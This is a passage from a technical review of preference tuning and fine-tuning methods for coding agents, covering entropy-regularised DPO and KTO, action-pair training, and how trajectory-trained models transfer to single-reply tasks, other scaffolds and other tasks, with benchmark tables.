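Their method also rewards entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many different responses. In the notation used earlier for trajectories, each run gets the value

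$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid h_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)^{\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)}},$$

and the loss is −log σ((γ + λ)(R⁺ − R⁻)), where R⁺ belongs to the passing run and R⁻ to the failing one. The weight γ keeps the student close to the reference model, and λ rewards entropy. With λ at zero, this is ordinary DPO on whole runs.

The researchers mostly used γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, so the exponent is about 0.91. If the reference model is ten times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the best student under ordinary DPO would in theory keep that 10 to 1 ratio, while the entropy term would reduce it to about 8 to 1. With the DPO version, a measure of similarity between runs of the same task fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

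Yu and colleagues also made a KTO version. Resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified separate the effect of training from that of choosing among 16 attempts:

| Student | Untrained, % | SFT, % | Entropy DPO, % | Entropy KTO, % | Entropy KTO, best of 16, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
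| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, preference tuning with KTO added 7.8 points over SFT, and choosing among 16 attempts added another 7.8. A series of filters, including regression tests and a trained verifier, narrows the attempts, and a length rule then picks the longest remaining run on SWE-bench Verified but the shortest on SWE-bench Lite. Yu and colleagues justify this difference by the quality of the issue descriptions, but they also cite their own observations of the benchmarks, so the selection gains may be slightly overstated.

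Some of the training gain may also have come from new data. SFT used SWE-smith tasks, while preference tuning used R2E-Gym tasks and new runs by both the student and its teacher, GLM-4.5. Ordinary SFT on the successful new runs might have provided some of the same benefit, but the paper doesn't test this. It does compare the method with multi-turn DPO and KTO without the entropy term. The versions with the entropy term did better with a single attempt, and their lead grew with more attempts.

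Whole-run pairs can therefore work, despite the poor result in *SEAlign*. Yu and colleagues had thousands of tasks, compared with 186 in *SEAlign*, and their model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was already a competent agent.

### The student's own mistake as the worse action

Action pairs usually require several runs that reach the same point. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids this by starting from one expert trajectory. At each step, the current student proposes four actions. The method discards any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's action, and uses the most probable of the rest as the worse action in the pair. It never executes that action, so it needs no live environment.

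A pair built this way can differ in format as well as in the decision. If the expert's call follows the scaffold's style more closely, DPO may reward the style. Chen and Yuille describe the preference margin for a decision u⁺ over u⁻, written in tool schema φ, roughly as

$$\Delta_\phi = \bigl[G(u^+) - G(u^-)\bigr] + \bigl[H_\phi(u^+) - H_\phi(u^-)\bigr],$$

where G reflects the decision and H the way it is written. They therefore rewrite each trajectory under several schemas, for example with calls as lines of text or as JSON, or with the tools renamed. Both actions in a pair always use the same schema. If the format differences average out over the schemas, the remaining training signal concerns the decision. Some rewrites also insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the history.

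Chen and Yuille tested this on tool use, retail customer service and web navigation, but not on programming. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three training seeds.

| Training | Retail tasks completed, % | Web steps correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with rewritten trajectories | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 | 64.4 |

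Action pairs gave better results than whole-trajectory pairs on both tests. Retail scores also varied more with whole-trajectory DPO, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points compared with 3.5 for Agentic-DPO. Online reinforcement learning reached 40.0% on the retail tasks, but each training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, while an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

The rewriting helped most when the test used altered tools and prompts. Leaving it out lowered a 2B student's score on a tool-use benchmark from 85.5% to 76.6% on the altered version, compared with a drop from 90.9% to 88.0% on the standard version. Without SFT before preference tuning, the student produced no valid actions. Removing the SFT term from the preference-tuning loss lowered its score on the standard version to 72.5%.

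The method may be riskier for code because it treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. In the page-count example, reading the test file before the source would be as good as the expert's choice, but DPO would teach the student to avoid it. A coding version would probably need to run the alternatives for a few steps, or at least limit the pairs to clear errors such as submitting without a test.

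### Trajectory pairs against finished-program pairs

No published study appears to compare trajectory pairs with finished-program pairs on the same tasks. A researcher could do so using the runs behind *SEAlign*. One student model would train on the action pairs, and another would train on pairs of passing and failing patches for the same issue, with the files the agent had opened included in the prompt.

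The closest result for repository issues comes from short workflow runs. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B with DPO on 4,093 pairs of passing and failing runs. SFT alone reached 20.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and SFT followed by DPO reached 22.4%, a difference of eight issues. The DPO data included successes achieved only after hints. Without the hints, the DPO version apparently scored 19.8%, so these pairs may have added nothing to SFT. The gains from the agent trajectories were larger, but the models, tasks and scaffolds differed.

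*SEAlign* also tested its students on HumanEvalFix, where a model repairs a short faulty function. In an agent scaffold, SFT and action pairs together raised the 14B model's score from 31.1% to 62.8%, but its score when answering directly fell from 54.3% to 52.4%. Agent training therefore seems to have done little to improve its code repair in a single reply, much as UltraInteract's pairs helped mainly on the multi-turn test.

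Preference pairs made of finished programs can't teach a model to avoid some of an agent's faults. For example, a patch doesn't show whether the agent got stuck repeating an action, so a pair of patches can't be used to penalise that. After the full training, the share of the 14B model's SWE-bench Lite runs that got stuck this way fell from 35% to 22%.

For short programming problems, the location of a mistake may matter less. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) argues that a model can recover from any faulty program by writing a correct one in the next turn. If so, comparing finished programs captures most of what matters. An agent that is searching the wrong part of a repository usually can't recover in one turn, because it first has to find the right code. Pairs that show where the search went wrong should therefore be more valuable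 for repository tasks.

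## How trained agents perform outside their training format

Fine-tuning on trajectories trains a student model on one kind of work in one scaffold. Its users may run it in another scaffold or give it different tasks, and some will want only a single reply.

### Writing a missing method

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested the two SWE-agent-LM models, which had been trained on SWE-smith trajectories, on a task that needs no agent. The researchers removed one method at a time from Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. They gave the model the method's signature, a description of what it should do and the rest of the source file, and had it write the missing code. They then checked the code with Django's own tests. The test set has 359 methods, half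 of them at most four lines long.

The researchers also ran the task in the SWE-agent scaffold, where the agent gets the description and the file's path but has to open the file, add the method and submit. If the agent runs out of steps, the scaffold submits its work so far.

| Model | One reply, % | Agent, 10 steps, % | Agent, 75 steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.92 | 0.0 | not tested |
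| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.85 | 24.51 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.07 | 8.59 | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.57 | 39.62 | 63.51 |

In the one-reply column, trajectory training lowered the 7B model's score by 47 points, mostly because of formatting. On 113 methods that the original model had written correctly, about two thirds of the net loss, the trained model produced output that the test script couldn't run, usually because it wrapped the code in agent-style tags. Another 54 answers had faulty indentation. The model could still write many of these methods, since it solved about 88 of them in the scaffold but only 21 in a direct reply. The 32B model kept to the requested format, and its score rose by 2.5 points. That gain amounts to nine methods and may be due to chance.

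The scaffold itself can lower a model's score. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 27 points lower with a limit of ten steps than in a single reply, but only 3 points (11 methods) lower with 75 steps, so most of the loss came from running out of steps. Even with 75 steps, the agent only roughly matched the single reply, because there is little to search for in this task.

The original 32B model lost 55 points in the ten-step scaffold, so trajectory training helped a lot there. Without a 75-step run of the original model, it is unclear whether the training taught the model to use the tools at all or only to finish sooner.

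### Other tasks with a single reply

Shibaev and colleagues tested seven public models trained for SWE-bench on three more single-reply tasks. In the first, the model receives half of a Django method, without a description, and writes the rest. In the second, it receives a file with one broken method and the tests' error output, and rewrites that method. The third consists of 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows each model's change from its starting point, in percentage points.

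| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Missing method | Half-written method | Broken method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
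| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Six of the seven models got worse at fixing broken methods in a single reply, which is surprising because they had been trained specifically to fix bugs. OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes ignored the requested format, but the others mostly followed it. Three of the 32B models lost between 5.6 and 7.2 points, or 20 to 26 methods each. The similar size of these drops makes chance a less likely explanation, although all three were measured against the same single baseline run. The models may have come to rely on running code before they commit to a fix.

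DeepSWE-Preview is the only model that improved on most of these tasks. It was trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts instead of by imitating a teacher, and reinforcement learning may disturb other skills less. But it also started from a different model, Qwen3-32B, so this is only weak evidence that the training method made the difference.

Across the three Django tasks and all seven models, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Formatting caused 47% of the new failures. The rest were failed tests and other errors in the code itself, so a test script that accepted misformatted answers wouldn't remove the whole loss.

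Training on single-shot pairs caused similar damage. Shibaev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on about 3,180 pairs for each Django task. The score on the trained task always rose, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tasks fell. The 7B model trained on half-written methods dropped from 52.9% to 19.8% on missing ones. A similar share of scores fell for the seven public models, 18 of 28. The problem therefore seems to come from narrow training of any kind, not from trajectories in particular. OpenCodeInterpreter always included single-shot pairs in its training data, and its models' single-shot scores barely changed whichever dialogues they were trained on.

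### Moving to another scaffold

Moving a trained agent to a different scaffold changes less than asking it for single replies, since it still acts and reads results, but the tools and their format differ. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. For its mid-training, the Qwen team used a larger Qwen model to generate trajectories in six scaffolds. Training on more tokens from a scaffold steadily improved results in that scaffold, but transfer to others was limited. Transfer was poor from OpenHands to SWE-agent and moderate in the other direction. The report shows these transfer scores only in a chart.

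Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, report exact figures for finished models. Their software passes a scaffold's requests to any chosen model without changing the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, they tested four fine-tuned models and the two models these were fine-tuned from. Mini-swe-agent is a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only shell commands.

| Model | OpenHands, % | Claude Code, % | OpenCode, % | mini-swe-agent, % |
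|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more dependent on the scaffold. This is true in percentage points. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst scaffolds is 14 and 21 points for the untrained models and 28 to 44 for the trained ones. But a model whose best score is 29% can't fall by 44 points. As a share of the best score, the gap is smaller for SERA than for the untrained Qwen3-32B, and slightly smaller for Nex-N1 too.

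Comparing each trained model with its untrained version in the same scaffold is more useful. The trained model did better in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where most runs contained no usable action because OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool calls. SWE-Lego gained 30 points in mini-swe-agent, more than the 24 it gained in OpenHands, where its trajectories came from. The OpenHands column is less reliable than the others because most of its figures are published scores from other setups. For example, SERA's 54.2% seems to come from SWE-agent, the scaffold that Shen and colleagues used.

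Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the losses come from planning habits, meaning how a model divides up the work and when it stops exploring and starts editing. To test this, they had GLM-4.7 write a plan in Claude Code and then carry it out, and kept 576 successful runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on these runs and tested it with and without a separate planning phase.

| Scaffold | No plan: before, % | After, % | Own plan: before, % | After, % |
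|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 |

The paper reports gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points on the two unseen scaffolds, but it compares the trained model given a plan with the untrained model given none. With the same prompting before and after, training added 1.6 to 2.0 points in OpenCode and 3.8 to 5.2 in mini-swe-agent. Some of the benefit did carry over, though the OpenCode gain is only eight to ten more issues solved.

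It is less clear that planning itself carried over. The experiments included no student trained on the same teacher's ordinary Claude Code runs, so any good trajectories might have worked as well. A student trained only on the planning turns scored 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan. During those turns the teacher reads the repository without changing it, so this student may mainly have learned to explore, as students trained on DeepSeek's careful runs did in Terminal-Lego.

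The two papers' results are compatible. Both found the largest gains in the training scaffold, and *DCAS* adds that gains in other scaffolds are usually smaller rather than absent. How much of the gain transfers may depend on what the student model still has to learn. Qwen3-32B started as a weak agent, so SWE-Lego's trajectories could teach it general skills such as finding the right file. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B already resolved over 40% of issues, so more of its remaining gain could come from adapting to Claude Code.

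### Training on several scaffolds and formats

One remedy is to vary the scaffold in the training data. The Qwen team also varied how tools are described and called, using up to 21 templates. With the amount of data fixed, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of templates grew. The finished model scored 70.6% in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-swe-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands, a smaller spread than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 68.4% to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to this consistency. The model was less consistent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where its scores ranged from 25.8% to 36.2% across four setups.

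Training on trajectories in many formats doesn't ensure that a model performs well in every scaffold. Nex-N1 was trained this way, yet it scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. Singhal and colleagues included agent trajectories from more than ten scaffolds in their mid-training mix. After mid-training and a short SFT stage, their larger model outperformed a version without mid-training in every scaffold they tried, by an average of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing scaffolds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) credits 1.3 billion tokens of such trajectories with better generalisation in internal tests, but gives no scores.

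*Harness-S* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4B model to succeed in its main scaffold. For tasks the model failed there, it learned from modified versions of the scaffold that had solved them. In two outside scaffolds, this model beat one trained on a fixed mixture, though it scored lower in them than in its main scaffold.

Newer models may need less of this help. In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 64.0% in OpenHands, 62.4% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenCode before any further training. Those scores span about 7 points, while those of Qwen3-32B, also before further training, span 11 points in the same three scaffolds.

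### Moving to another task

An agent can also be given different tasks in the same scaffold. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) presents SWE-Playground, which produces training data for several kinds of task. A language model invents a software project and divides it into steps, an agent writes tests for each step, and another agent writes the code. The researchers collected 280 of these general trajectories from 28 projects. They then planted bugs in the finished projects to collect 213 trajectories of repairing an issue and 183 of writing a test that exposes a bug. For another 28 trajectories, they emptied every function and had the agent rebuild the whole project.

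Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on different parts of this collection. In SWT-Bench, the agent must write tests that reproduce a reported issue, and in Commit-0 it must rebuild a library.

| Training data | Trajectories | Issue repair (SWE-bench Verified), % | Test writing (SWT-Bench), % | Library building (Commit-0), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 5.21 |
| Issue repair | 213 | 11.0 | 0.72 | 6.81 |
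| General | 280 | 8.6 | 2.54 | 7.50 |
| General and issue repair | 493 | 11.0 | not reported | not reported |
| All four kinds | 704 | 17.0 | 4.48 | 8.46 |

Training on repair alone did not help with test writing. Tests written after this training covered 4.8% of the code that the real fix had changed, down from 7.6% before training, while the full mixture raised coverage to 24.2%. The differences in test writing are small in absolute terms, since the scores range from about two solved tasks to a dozen. General trajectories produced about three quarters of the repair gain without containing any repair tasks, and did slightly better on the other two benchmarks.

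Adding 280 general trajectories to the repair data did not change the repair score, but adding the test-writing and library trajectories as well raised it from 11.0% to 17.0%, a gain of 30 issues. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to those two kinds of task. Practice in writing tests that expose bugs could well help an agent fix them, but the full mixture is also 43% larger than the mixture of repair and general data, and each score seems to come from one training run. A mixture of 493 trajectories drawn from all four kinds would have separated the effect of variety from that of size.

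At 32B, the model without fine-tuning solved 9.4% of the test-writing tasks. Earlier models trained on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym repairs solved only 3.3%, while SWE-smith's model solved 13.8% and the model trained on the SWE-Playground mixture solved 18.1%. Training on repairs can therefore make a model worse at writing tests, but it doesn't always. Replacing repairs with short programs doesn't solve this, since Xie and colleagues found that training on short programs transferred poorly to repository issues.

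### Mixing agent data with general data

Mixing in ordinary instruction data is meant to protect skills that trajectories don't exercise, and it may also make the agent better. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a 7B model for mathematics and web research, reports that fine-tuning the model only on agent data made it worse at interacting with tools. The paper attributes this to the loss of instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that mixing general and agent data throughout training worked better than training on general data first and agent data afterwards, but it gives no scores for either finding.

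Agent trajectories make up 3.54% of the roughly 4.9 million records in the final mix. Their share of the tokens must be larger, because trajectories are long. The proportion is also a poor guide for training a coding agent, since the developers acknowledge that the model's results on repository work are still modest.

The older CodeAct experiment, which did report scores, supports the same conclusion. Both models it fine-tuned did better on new agent tasks after training on the mixture than after training on trajectories alone. Training on trajectories alone also ruined their chat ability.

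Qwen3-Coder-Next is a recent example of a strong agent that remained good at single replies. Its training included single-turn questions and reinforcement learning on programming problems with tests. On EvalPlus, which consists of short functions, it scored 86.6%, compared with 89.0% for Qwen3-Next, a general model built on the same pretrained base. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, it scored 58.9%, compared with 51.8% for Qwen3-Next. These are two separately trained models, not one model before and after trajectory SFT, so the comparison shows that a model trained as an agent can still be good at single replies, but not which part of the training preserved that skill.

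### Where single-shot data is still the better choice

Single-shot pairs are the better choice for a feature that always gets the relevant code and returns one answer, such as completing a method in an editor. In the Django experiments, training on pairs raised the 32B model's score by 14.5 points on half-written methods and 8.9 points on broken ones. All four 32B models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench-style tasks got worse on half-written methods. The pairs had an advantage because they came from the same repository as the test, but a company tuning a model for its own code would have that advantage too.

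The pairs are also easy to produce. For missing and half-written methods, a script can cut the methods out of existing code, and a language model only has to supply descriptions. At test time, a model trained on the pairs needs one call instead of dozens. But when the task was to write a whole method from a description, trajectory-trained 32B models scored between 66.6% and 68.8%, compared with 71.0% for the model trained on pairs, so a developer who already has a trajectory-trained model may not need a second one for that task.

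Single-shot pairs can also help an agent that mainly lacks knowledge of a narrow field. *QuantCode Model* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on requests for trading strategies, each paired with finished code. Before fine-tuning, allowing up to ten turns of feedback raised the success rate only from 32.3% on the first attempt to 32.5%. Afterward, it raised the rate from 58.3% to 79.5%, although the training pairs contained no feedback.

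Part of that gain probably came from recovering abilities the model had lost. According to the paper, the further pretraining on raw trading code just before this stage had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions and use feedback in a conversation. The pairs were in chat format, so they may have restored those abilities as well as teaching the model to write strategies. The experiment did not test training on trajectories, which might have raised the ten-turn score further but would have required running the teacher's code at every turn.
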